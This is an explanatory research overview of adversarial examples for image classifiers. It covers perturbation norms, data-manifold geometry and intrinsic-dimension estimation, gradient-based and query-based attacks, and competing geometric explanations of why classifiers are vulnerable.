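# Adversarial examples and the data manifold: where different attacks land and what that means for detection

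## What are adversarial examples, the data manifold and the main types of attack?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model answers wrongly while the correct answer stays the same. For example, an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into classes) may recognise a cat in a photograph, then report a truck after an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces the idea to 2004, when researchers got spam past linear e-mail filters by editing the messages. The name came around 2014 from work by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, which showed that surprisingly small edits could fool deep neural networks.

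Natural images take up very little of the space of all possible images, and researchers usually picture them as lying near a thin, curved surface in that space, called the data manifold. If an attack pushes an image off this surface, a defender might detect it by measuring how far off it is. Whether this can work depends on where adversarial examples lie, which may differ from one attack to another.

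### A wrong answer within a budget

Suppose a classifier assigns the probability $p(c \mid x)$ to class $c$ when it receives the input $x$, whose correct class is $c^*$. In the form that Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give, an attacker looks for a change $\delta$ such that

$$\arg\max_{c}\, p(c \mid x+\delta) \neq c^{*} \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon .$$

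The first condition requires the model's top answer to be wrong. The second limits the size of the change to at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it predicts the particular wrong class the attacker chose.

Neither condition refers to the true class of the altered image, so the budget has to keep that class unchanged. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* that attackers limit the change so that the correct label stays the same. This convention is only approximate. Carlini and Wagner (2016), whose attack appears below, concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no distance measure perfectly matches human judgments of similarity.

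Three common norms measure how much an adversarial example differs from the original image. The $L_0$ norm counts the pixels that differ. The $L_2$ norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, however many values change.

An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. The usual $L_\infty$ budget for such images is 8/255, about 0.031, which allows every number to move up or down by as much as 8 of the 255 brightness steps at once. If they all move by the full amount, the $L_2$ length of the change is $(8/255)\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$. Turning one black pixel white has almost the same $L_2$ length, $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$, but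 its $L_\infty$ size is 1, about 32 times the budget. The two norms therefore permit very different changes, and a result under one need not carry over to the other. Budgets also vary with the model. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) uses a budget of only 3/255 for attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images to text.

Even the CIFAR-10 budget is more than enough to defeat a network without defences. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. Nobody can check every permitted change, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the images still classified correctly, which gives an upper limit on robust accuracy. One conventionally trained network in the study by Salvatore and colleagues classified 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%.

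Szegedy's group had instead looked for the smallest change that produces the wrong answer, with no budget fixed in advance. This difference affects where the adversarial examples land. A smallest-change attack stops close to the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the classifier's answer changes. A fixed-budget attack can go well past the boundary, as long as it stays within $\epsilon$ of the original.

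### The data manifold

Ambient space is the space of all possible inputs. For CIFAR-10, it is a 3,072-dimensional cube in which each point is an image. A random point in this cube looks like coloured static. The manifold hypothesis holds that natural data lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) describes such surfaces as generally twisted and curved, with data spread unevenly over them. One of the paper's datasets shows why the hypothesis is plausible. It contains 598 pictures of a face, each with 4,096 brightness values, but the pictures differ only in pose and lighting, so a few numbers would be enough to specify each one.

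The number of dials is the intrinsic dimension, which *Curvature-Aware Radius Shrinkage for Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2026) defines as the smallest number of local coordinates that describe the manifold around any point on it. Subtracting the intrinsic dimension $d$ from the ambient dimension $D$ gives the codimension, the number of independent directions that leave the manifold. A rolled-up sheet of paper in a room has intrinsic dimension 2 and codimension 1.

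At any point on the manifold, the directions that run along it are tangent directions. In the face pictures, turning the head a little or moving the lamp is a tangent move. Directions at right angles to the manifold are normal directions, and adding unrelated noise to each pixel is mostly a normal move. Any small change splits into two such parts,

$$\delta = \delta_{\text{tangent}} + \delta_{\text{normal}}, \qquad \|\delta\|_2^2 = \|\delta_{\text{tangent}}\|_2^2 + \|\delta_{\text{normal}}\|_2^2 .$$

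On average, the tangent part of a step in a random direction accounts for $d/D$ of the squared length. A typical estimate of the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 is about 20, which gives 20/3,072, or less than 1%. Random noise therefore points almost entirely off the manifold. Attackers do not choose directions at random, so the split for an attack has to be measured.

An on-manifold adversarial example lies on the data manifold, or on a learned approximation of it, and an off-manifold example does not. The distinction is less clear in practice because camera noise scatters real photographs slightly around the manifold in every direction. Nobody has an equation for the manifold of natural images either, so every reported distance to it is a distance to an approximation.

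### How researchers estimate intrinsic dimension

The participation ratio is the simpler of two common estimates. It starts from the covariance matrix of the data, whose eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ give the variance along $D$ perpendicular directions, and it combines them as

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_{j} \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_{j} \lambda_j^2} .$$

The participation ratio is 1 if one direction holds all the variance and $D$ if all $D$ directions hold equal shares. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2. The ratio measures how evenly the variance is spread across directions and ignores curvature, so it can overestimate the dimension of curved data. Points on a circle need only one coordinate, the angle, but they spread equally in two directions, so their participation ratio is 2. The ratio can also underestimate the dimension when a few directions dominate the variance.

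The two-nearest-neighbour method, which Facco and colleagues introduced, copes better with curvature because it looks only at each point's immediate surroundings. For every data point, one measures the distance $r_1$ to its nearest neighbour and $r_2$ to its second nearest, and takes the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$. The volume of a ball of radius $r$ grows as $r^d$, so the more dimensions there are, the more room lies just beyond the first neighbour, and the closer the ratio tends to be to 1. If the density of the data is roughly constant out to the second neighbour, it cancels from the ratio, and the share of points with a ratio of at most $\mu$ is

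$$F(\mu) = 1 - \mu^{-d}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = -\frac{\log\left(1 - F(\mu)\right)}{\log \mu} .$$

In practice, we sort the ratios, plot $-\log(1-F)$ against $\log \mu$, fit a straight line through the origin and take its slope as $d$. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) also gives a simpler formula for $d$, $\log 2$ divided by the logarithm of the median ratio. By that formula, the median ratio is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a sheet and 1.035 in 20 dimensions.

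The method estimated 13.91 dimensions for 2,500 points from a 14-dimensional cube, and 2.01 for a "Swiss roll", a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three dimensions. For a 20-dimensional dataset with extreme outliers, it estimated 6.05 when the fit included every point and 22.16 after Facco's group dropped the 10% of points with the largest ratios.

Noise can also inflate the estimate. The group took a flat two-dimensional sheet and added slight noise in 20 other directions. With around 1,000 points the estimate was 2. With many more points it climbed, because neighbours were so close that noise made up much of the distance between them. The intrinsic dimension of real data therefore depends on the scale at which it is measured. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, later built estimators that use more distant neighbours.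 These estimators tolerate noise better and show how the dimension changes with scale. Conversely, the two-neighbour estimate comes out too low unless the sample grows exponentially with $d$.

For single CIFAR-10 classes, Salvatore and colleagues found a participation ratio of about 10 and a two-neighbour dimension of about 20, and they judged their samples large enough for these low values to be reliable. For larger photographs, with 150,528 numbers each, the estimates were about 20 and 45. The two methods' estimates differ by about a factor of two, but this hardly affects the codimension. Even if the true dimension for CIFAR-10 were 45, more than 3,000 independent directions would lead off the manifold.

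### What the attacker can see

Attacks differ in the access they require. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls an attack white-box if the attacker knows the whole system and black-box if the attacker can do little more than submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. NIST further divides black-box query attacks by whether the model returns scores or only a label.

| What the attacker has | Usual name | Examples |
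|---|---|---|
| The model's parameters, and so its gradients | White-box | FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner |
| A score for every class | Black-box, score-based | Square Attack |
| Only the predicted class | Black-box, decision-based or hard-label | Boundary Attack |
| A substitute model | Black-box, transfer | A white-box attack on the substitute |

Attacks on language models can be sorted the same way, although text changes by whole words or word fragments and cannot be adjusted by tiny amounts as a pixel's brightness can.

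### Attacks that follow the gradient

During training, a loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how wrong a model with parameters $\theta$ is about an input $x$ with label $y$. Its gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. Anyone who has the model can calculate this gradient with little compute.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses it once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the rule

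$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

FGSM changes every input value by the full budget, up or down, whichever raises the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the input, no other change within the $L_\infty$ budget would raise it more. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, these changes shift the output by $\epsilon m n$, so the effect grows with the number of inputs even though each change stays at $\epsilon$. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, FGSM with a budget of 0.25 caused error rates of 99.9% in a simple linear classifier and 89.4% in a neural network.

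Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test with the rule

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of allowed changes. The projection $\Pi$ returns the image to the allowed region after each step. For an $L_\infty$ budget it simply clips every number to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. Attackers usually start from a random point in the region and may repeat the run from others.

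Mądry's group restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several images. The final losses were nearly equal, so they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. But even for the same image and model, the end points were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, and the directions from the image to them were nearly perpendicular to each other.

Carlini and Wagner's attack belongs to the smallest-change tradition. They designed it against defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and it succeeded every time. *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks* (2018) sets out the $L_2$ version, which minimises over a free variable $w$

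$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x'), \qquad x' = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(w) + 1\right),$$

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right).$$

Here $Z_i$ is the model's raw score for class $i$ before it is converted to a probability, and $t$ is the class the attacker wants. The first term keeps the image close to the original. The second falls as the target class's score rises relative to the highest score among the other classes, and it stays constant once the target leads by $\kappa$. After that, only the distance term affects the optimisation, and it moves the image back towards the original. With $\kappa = 0$ the result lies just across the decision boundary, while a larger $\kappa$ makes the model more confident in its error but requires a larger change to the image. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the terms, and the tanh function keeps every pixel value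 between 0 and 1. For the $L_\infty$ version, *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) gives a distance term that penalises only the part of each pixel's change above a threshold.

### Attacks that search by trial and error

An attacker without access to gradients can still test random changes to an image. Square Attack, which Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2020, does this using the model's class scores. Javeri and colleagues describe attacks of this kind as tracking the gap between the top score and the runner-up, and keeping a random change only if it shrinks that gap. Square Attack changes square patches at random places in the image, so its perturbations look blocky, while those of PGD look like fine noise.

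Boundary Attack uses only the model's predicted labels, and NIST credits it as the first attack to do so. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and that may look nothing like the original. It then takes a random walk along the decision boundary, gradually moving closer to the original and discarding any step after which the model answers correctly.

### Where the two families overlap

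Trial and error can also recover the gradient. An attacker with access to scores draws $m$ random directions $u_i$, takes a short step of length scale $\mu$ along each, and averages the directions according to how much the loss $f$ changed:

$$\widehat{\nabla} f(x) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{f(x + \mu u_i) - f(x)}{\mu}\, u_i .$$

The attacker then takes PGD steps with this estimate in place of the true gradient. Labels alone can also be enough, as in HopSkipJump, which extends Boundary Attack by estimating the gradient direction at the boundary. These attacks have only black-box access, but they approximate the path of a white-box attack, and the approximation improves with the number of queries. It is crude with few queries because the estimate is a weighted sum of $m$ random directions and must lie in their span. NIST reports that recent successful attacks typically use under 1,000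 queries in total, fewer than the 3,072 dimensions of even a CIFAR-10 image. Transfer attacks are also hard to classify as purely black-box or white-box, since the attacker follows exact gradients, but those of a different model.

Authors also use the labels loosely. Moitra, Kim and Panda (2022), in *Adversarial Detection without Model Information*, count Auto-PGD and AutoAttack as score-based. But Auto-PGD is a form of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, and it computes gradients. AutoAttack, as Wan and Yang note, combines white-box and black-box methods. Moitra's group report that a detector trained on gradient-based attacks also detects some score-based ones, but part of that result is generalization from one kind of gradient-based attack to another.

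These definitions specify what the attacker knows and how the next candidate is generated, but not where the output lies relative to the data manifold. The only limits on the result are the norm and the range of valid pixel values. An attacker with gradients can restrict every step to a learned model of the manifold, while an attacker without them who adds independent noise to each pixel will leave the manifold almost at once, because nearly all directions lead off it. Attacks with identical access can also end up at different distances from the manifold. *Hard-label Manifolds* (2021) compared label-only attacks with variants that search a lower-dimensional space, and the variants reduced the distance to the manifold by up to half.

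## Why might a small step off the manifold fool a classifier?

Training examples lie on or near the data manifold, so training corrects a classifier's answers only there. Elsewhere in ambient space, the answers depend on how the classifier happens to extend what it learned. If the decision boundary runs close to the manifold, a small step off the manifold can cross it, even when the classifier labels every natural image correctly. Researchers have proposed several reasons why the boundary would run there.

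### Pockets and linearity

Szegedy and colleagues suggested in their original paper that adversarial examples lie in pockets of extremely low probability. A test set would almost never include a point from such a pocket, yet there would be a pocket close to virtually every test image. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which lie densely among the real numbers. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) turns this analogy into a classifier that separates positive from negative numbers, but gets every rational number wrong and every irrational number right. A random real number is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier passes any random test, but there are errors arbitrarily close to every number. The analogy does not explain why training would produce such a rule. Szegedy's group pointed to the strong non-linearity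 of deep networks.

Recent measurements are evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the nearest point on the decision boundary for each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images. They then searched for the nearest boundary point in a direction at right angles to the first, and continued this way for about 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly, and it usually stayed short between these directions too. The group concluded that adversarial examples fill large, continuous regions. Fifty directions are few out of 3,072, but an imperfect search can only overestimate the distance to the nearest boundary point, so the boundary may be closer than they measured.

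Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to linearity, which lets many tiny pixel changes add up to a large change in the classifier's output. Tanay and Griffin object that the output also grows with the number of pixels, so the change in output need not grow relative to it. To check, they enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, added a little noise, and trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places a flat boundary as far as possible from the examples. The error rate was 2.7% at both sizes. Fooling the SVM on 99% of the test images took an $L_2$ change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

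They also constructed two classes of images for which a linear SVM has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The SVM learned to ignore the left half, so changing its answer required turning a black half white or a white half black, which also changes the true class. High dimension and linearity are therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples.

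A small MNIST experiment also gives the linear account only partial support. Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, trained networks with different penalties on large weights and attacked them with FGSM. Networks with smaller weights were less confident on the attacked images but not consistently more accurate.

Input dimension does seem to matter for deep networks. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found that adversarial examples became easier to construct as the number of input dimensions rose, across several image datasets and network designs. They left open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

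### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is based on the angle at which the boundary crosses the data. Suppose the data lie on a thin sheet, and the boundary cuts through it between the two classes and extends above and below it. If the boundary is perpendicular to the sheet, the shortest way across it from any example is along the sheet, towards the other class. If the boundary tilts close to the sheet, it passes just above or below the examples, so the shortest way across is off the sheet.

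A small example shows how strong the effect can be. Let the inputs have $D$ coordinates. One class sits at $+1$ on the first axis and the other at $-1$, and all the other coordinates are zero. The data manifold is then the first axis. Consider the classifier that reports the sign of

$$f(x) = x_1 + t\,(x_2 + x_3 + \dots + x_D).$$

The number $t$ sets the tilt. Since $x_2, \dots, x_D$ are zero for all the data, $f$ equals $+1$ on one class and $-1$ on the other whatever the value of $t$, and the classifier is never wrong. An attacker who stays on the first axis has to move an example by 1 to reach the boundary. An attacker who can move in any direction needs only

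$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(D-1)t^2}} \ \text{ in } L_2 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{1}{1+(D-1)t} \ \text{ in } L_\infty .$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions, and $t = 0.1$, these distances are about 0.18 and 0.003. The table gives the distances for other tilts, along with the share of the gradient's squared length that points along the manifold.

| Tilt $t$ | $L_2$ distance to the boundary | $L_\infty$ distance to the boundary | Share of the gradient along the manifold |
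|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.032 | 77% |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.0032 | 3.2% |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 0.03% |

Even a tilt of 0.01 cuts the $L_\infty$ distance by a factor of about 30 but hardly changes the $L_2$ distance. An $L_\infty$ attacker can change all 3,071 unused coordinates at once without increasing the perturbation's $L_\infty$ norm, so a tiny weight on each is enough to shorten the distance this much.

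The example also shows why random noise rarely fools a classifier that an attacker can fool easily. At $t = 0.1$, a random step typically has to be about 10 units long to change $f$ by 1, which is around 55 times the length of the best step. Almost all of a random step is off the manifold too, but the effects of its components on $f$ mostly cancel.

Real data vary a little in every direction, so tilting the boundary reduces accuracy somewhat. For normally distributed data, Tanay and Griffin calculated how many answers change when a boundary tilts towards a direction of low variance. If the variance in that direction is one millionth of the variance across the boundary, tilting from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the answers. A classifier with a tilted boundary can therefore be almost as accurate as one with an upright boundary, but much easier to fool with small perturbations.

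Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting, in which a classifier fits accidents of its training set. They trained SVMs on the MNIST 3s and 7s with seven levels of regularisation, a penalty that discourages overfitting, and measured tilt against a boundary halfway between the average 3 and the average 7. The classifier tilted about 4 degrees from this boundary with strong regularisation and about 83 degrees with weak regularisation. Test error was lowest at intermediate levels. With weak regularisation, the adversarial changes were small and looked like noise, as they do for deep networks, so Tanay and Griffin conjectured that overfitting is also the cause in deep networks.

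Preprocessing can produce an extreme tilt in the decision boundary. After the data was scaled to equal variance in every direction, the best regularised SVM had a test error of 1.5%, but a change of about $10^{-18}$ was enough to fool it. The scaling had inflated directions in which the data barely varied.

The same experiments also show that overfitting does not explain a tilt towards directions in which the data do not vary. The SVMs never tilted that way, because doing so does not help to fit any training example. In the worked example, the data vary in only one direction, so overfitting could not have produced the tilt. If deep networks have large weights in directions without variation, something other than overfitting must have produced them.

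### The tube around the manifold

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, ask what a classifier would have to learn to be robust. They give each class its own manifold and assume that the manifolds do not touch. The set of all points within $\epsilon$ of a manifold is a tube around it. A classifier has no adversarial examples of size $\epsilon$ if it is right throughout the tube of every class. Each manifold has only $d$ intrinsic dimensions, but its tube has the full $D$ dimensions of the ambient space, so a classifier can be accurate on natural data by being right on the manifolds and still be wrong elsewhere in the tubes.

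The safest boundary consists of the points whose two nearest classes are equally far away. Its distance $r$ from the nearest point of the data is the largest that any boundary can have. Both the boundary and $r$ depend on the norm.

The conflict between norms follows from this dependence. The proof assumes two classes that form concentric spheres. The safest boundary for $L_2$ is then a third sphere halfway between them, but the safest boundary for $L_\infty$ comes much closer to the inner sphere in places. Its smallest $L_2$ distance from the data is of the order of $r/\sqrt{D}$. With radii 1 and 3 in 3,072 dimensions, the proof's formula puts a point on the $L_\infty$ boundary about 0.05 from the inner sphere, while the $L_2$ boundary stays at a distance of 1. No single boundary can be the safest for both norms here, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell expect the same for most curved data. They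 cite an MNIST network that Mądry's group had trained to resist $L_\infty$ attacks, whose accuracy fell to 35% under $L_2$ attacks. On the geometric account, the network had learned the $L_\infty$ robustness it was trained for, rather than overfitting to one norm as other researchers had said.

Their sampling theorem compares two ways of learning the tube. It applies to any $L_p$ norm and any $\epsilon$ below $r$, and it assumes that the training examples lie exactly on the manifolds with correct labels. Suppose every point of the manifold has a training example of its own class within a distance $\delta$. A point $q$ in the tube of one class is then at most $\epsilon + \delta$ from an example of that class, and at least $2r - \epsilon$ from every other class. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, is right about $q$ if

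$$\epsilon + \delta \le 2r - \epsilon, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad \delta \le 2(r-\epsilon).$$

Adversarial training teaches a network the correct labels for attacked versions of its training examples. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell model it as a learner that is guaranteed to be right only within a ball of radius $r$ around each training example. Such a learner needs $\epsilon + \delta \le r$, so its examples must be twice as close together.

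Halving the spacing between examples multiplies the number needed by a factor that grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension $d$. Under the $L_2$ norm, for two flat, parallel sheets a distance of 2 apart, the ball-based learner needs at least $2^{d/2}$ times as many examples as the nearest-neighbour classifier. At $d = 20$, roughly the two-neighbour estimate for one CIFAR-10 class, this is about 1,000 times as many.

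Codimension makes the balls cover even less. For the $L_2$ norm, a manifold of finite volume and a tube thin enough not to run into itself, balls of radius $\epsilon$ around $n$ training examples fill at most the fraction

$$\frac{n\,\epsilon^{d}}{\operatorname{vol}(\mathcal{M})} \cdot \frac{\pi^{d/2}\,\Gamma\!\left(\frac{D-d}{2}+1\right)}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{D}{2}+1\right)}$$

of the tube, where $\operatorname{vol}(\mathcal{M})$ is the $d$-dimensional volume of the manifold and $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions. The second factor depends only on the dimensions. For $d = 20$ and $D = 3{,}072$ it is about $10^{-27}$, and it goes to zero as the codimension grows. A related theorem concerns a flat, bounded sheet and balls of radius 1. The number of balls that cover the sheet does not depend on $D$, but the number that cover its tube grows at least like $(D-d)^{d/2}$.

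These theorems limit only what adversarial training can guarantee. A real network does not answer arbitrarily outside the balls, so it may classify points there correctly even without a guarantee. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested this on two parallel planes. Their adversarially trained network became more robust as they raised the number of training examples from 450 to 6,498, but it never matched a nearest-neighbour classifier given 450 examples.

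On MNIST the advantage of nearest neighbours is less clear. At an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5, the nearest-neighbour classifier kept 78% accuracy under attacks that reduced an adversarially trained network to 0%, but those attacks targeted the network. An attack that moved images away from neighbours of their own class and towards neighbours of other classes did fool the nearest-neighbour classifier, and some of the resulting images began to look like digits of the other class.

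A robust boundary may also require a larger network. The paper's last theorem again assumes concentric spheres and $L_2$ changes, and it considers a fully connected network of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides ambient space into regions and is linear within each. For its boundary to stay within a small distance $\tau$ of the safest one, the number of regions must grow exponentially with $D$.

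To isolate the effect of codimension, the two researchers trained ordinary networks on two concentric circles and added more and more unused dimensions. The circles stayed the same distance apart, so the safest boundary remained as far from the data as before, yet the networks steadily became easier to fool. This supports the codimension explanation, at least for toy data.

Their measurement of direction is weaker evidence. With 500 dimensions off the manifold, 93% of FGSM changes came within 10 degrees of the normal directions, but more than 99.9% of random changes would too. With only one such dimension the figure was 88%, but in that case the shortest path from one circle to the other is at right angles to both, so even a perfect boundary would give this result. When each class has its own manifold, the path to another class also leads off the manifold, so a step in a normal direction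 is suspicious only if it does not lead towards real examples of another class.

### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, place all natural images on one manifold and describe how training brings the decision boundary close to it. They trained a network on clusters of red and blue examples lying on a horizontal sheet in three-dimensional space. The boundary lay almost flat along the sheet, with shallow dimples that passed below the red clusters and above the blue ones, rather than forming the vertical walls between clusters that one might expect.

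In this model, training has two phases, clinging and then dimpling. An untrained network has a boundary with a random orientation. Where the boundary passes above the sheet, examples of one colour are on the wrong side, and training pushes the boundary down at those examples. Where it passes below the sheet, training pushes it up at examples of the other colour. Examples already on the correct side exert almost no force. Together, these pushes press the boundary against the sheet, and this clinging phase is usually fast. In the slower dimpling phase, small bends move the boundary to the correct side of each cluster.

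Steep gradients off the manifold make the dimples in the decision boundary easier to form. The distance from an example to the boundary is roughly the network's score divided by the slope of the score in that direction. If the score changes steeply with distance from the manifold, a shallow dimple is enough for a confident answer, so the boundary only has to bend gently. But with a shallow dimple, a tiny step off the manifold crosses the boundary. Shamir's group therefore regard ease of training and vulnerability as effects of the same steep gradients, which would also explain why robust networks tend to be less accurate.

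The model explains why adversarial changes look odd. The group's example is an attack that turns a cat into guacamole without adding anything green or mushy. If the direction from the cat to real guacamole images runs along the manifold, and the attack moves at right angles to the manifold, the change need not resemble guacamole. A step spread over thousands of unrelated pixel directions looks like faint noise.

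Shamir's group observed both phases directly on a line in a plane and on a plane in three dimensions, and also ran attack experiments on real images. But their explanation of why the phases occur is informal. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) also objects that the model depends on high curvature or sharp corners in the boundary, whereas Shamir's group describe the bends as gentle.

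Measurements by Paiton and colleagues suggest that decision boundaries bend gently. Near ordinary images, the boundaries of conventionally trained networks tended to curve away from the image, as a dimple would, and the researchers found no sign that sharp protrusions cause adversarial examples. But they did not locate the data manifold, so their results cannot show that the boundary follows it.

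### Gradients at right angles to the data

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved part of this picture for a simple case. They assume that the data lie exactly on a flat subspace, and that the network has a single hidden layer of $m$ ReLU neurons:

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(w_i^{\top} x,\, 0).$$

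Training changes only the first-layer weights $w_i$, which start at random values of a standard size. The output weights $u_i$ stay fixed at $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$.

Each training step adds multiples of the training examples to $w_i$. All the examples lie in the subspace, so the part of $w_i$ at right angles to it never changes. However long training lasts, that part keeps its random starting value. On the data it has no effect, because its product with every example is zero. Off the data it contributes a slope that training never corrected. If $k$ of the $m$ neurons are active at a point $x_0$ on the subspace, and $g = D - d$ is the codimension, the normal part of the gradient satisfies

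$$\left\| \nabla N(x_0)_{\text{normal}} \right\|_2 \ge \sqrt{\frac{k\,g}{2\,m\,D}}$$

with probability at least $1 - e^{-g/16}$. With half the neurons active and nearly all dimensions off the subspace, the bound is about 0.5. If each coordinate of the data has a size of about 1, the inputs have a length of about $\sqrt{D}$, so a score of moderate size can reverse over a comparatively short distance.

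A large gradient at one point does not guarantee that the classifier's answer changes further along, so Melamed's group also proved that some step does change it. The step's length is at most a constant times $N(x_0)$ if a fixed share of the neurons is active and a fixed share of the dimensions lies off the subspace. The same direction, or its opposite, works for every input. The proof requires $g \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2 D)$, which allows only about eight hidden neurons for 20-dimensional data in 3,072 dimensions. The group attribute this restriction to their proof technique, and they saw similar effects in deeper networks.

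If leftover starting weights are the cause, smaller starting weights should help. The group proved that smaller starting weights reduce the gradient perpendicular to the subspace. A penalty on large weights does too, because it shrinks the leftover part at every step. The group then trained three-layer networks on points from a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions and on MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions. Smaller starting weights in the first layer made off-subspace and unrestricted attacks harder but had almost no effect on attacks within the subspace.

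Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, doubt that leftover weights are the main cause. In theory, the weights of a fully converged network are combinations of its training examples, apart from their overall scale. For data on a flat subspace, the leftover part would then become negligible. They instead assume that each cluster also has its own small, random shift in all $D$ dimensions. The network can use these shifts to recognise the clusters, so it learns weights off the main subspace, and these persist at convergence.

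Their theorem covers fully converged two-layer ReLU networks on clusters with nearly perpendicular centres and limited noise. As the codimension grows, the off-manifold change that fools the network becomes arbitrarily small in $L_\infty$. In $L_2$ it levels off, and the paper's bound for it is no smaller than the bound for an on-manifold change. Under this theory, $L_\infty$ attackers can therefore succeed with especially small off-manifold steps, as in the tilted example.

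The same three researchers also trained networks to tell dogs from churches in photographs 64, 128 and 320 pixels wide. The estimated intrinsic dimension hardly changed, from about 29 to 31, while the ambient dimension rose from 12,288 to 307,200. All the networks reached about 99% accuracy, but those trained on larger images were easier to fool with $L_\infty$ PGD attacks. Adding plain grey borders to MNIST digits also made networks easier to fool. These results differ from those of Tanay and Griffin's test with enlarged digits, perhaps because that test used a linear classifier and added noise to every pixel. Such noise gives the data some variance in every direction, which discourages tilting.

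*Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same group, traces the problem to slow learning. In its illustration, a classifier has to separate birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most of them, but a few insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak varies much less, but it settles these cases. Gradient descent, the usual training method, has to take steps small enough for the high-variance feature, and at that step size it learns the low-variance feature slowly. If training stops once accuracy is high, the boundary is still poorly placed, close to the data. The group proved that the low-variance feature is learned more slowly in logistic regression and two-layer linear networks. They report that ordinary networks became considerably more robust with much longer training,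 or with optimisation methods that adjust for the difference in variance.

These explanations imply different remedies. Tanay and Griffin would add regularisation because they think the classifier has fitted its training set too closely, whereas the slow-learning account calls for longer training. Melamed's group would start training from smaller weights. The causes could coexist. None of the proofs covers a modern deep network on curved data, and Melamed's group left curved manifolds as an open problem.

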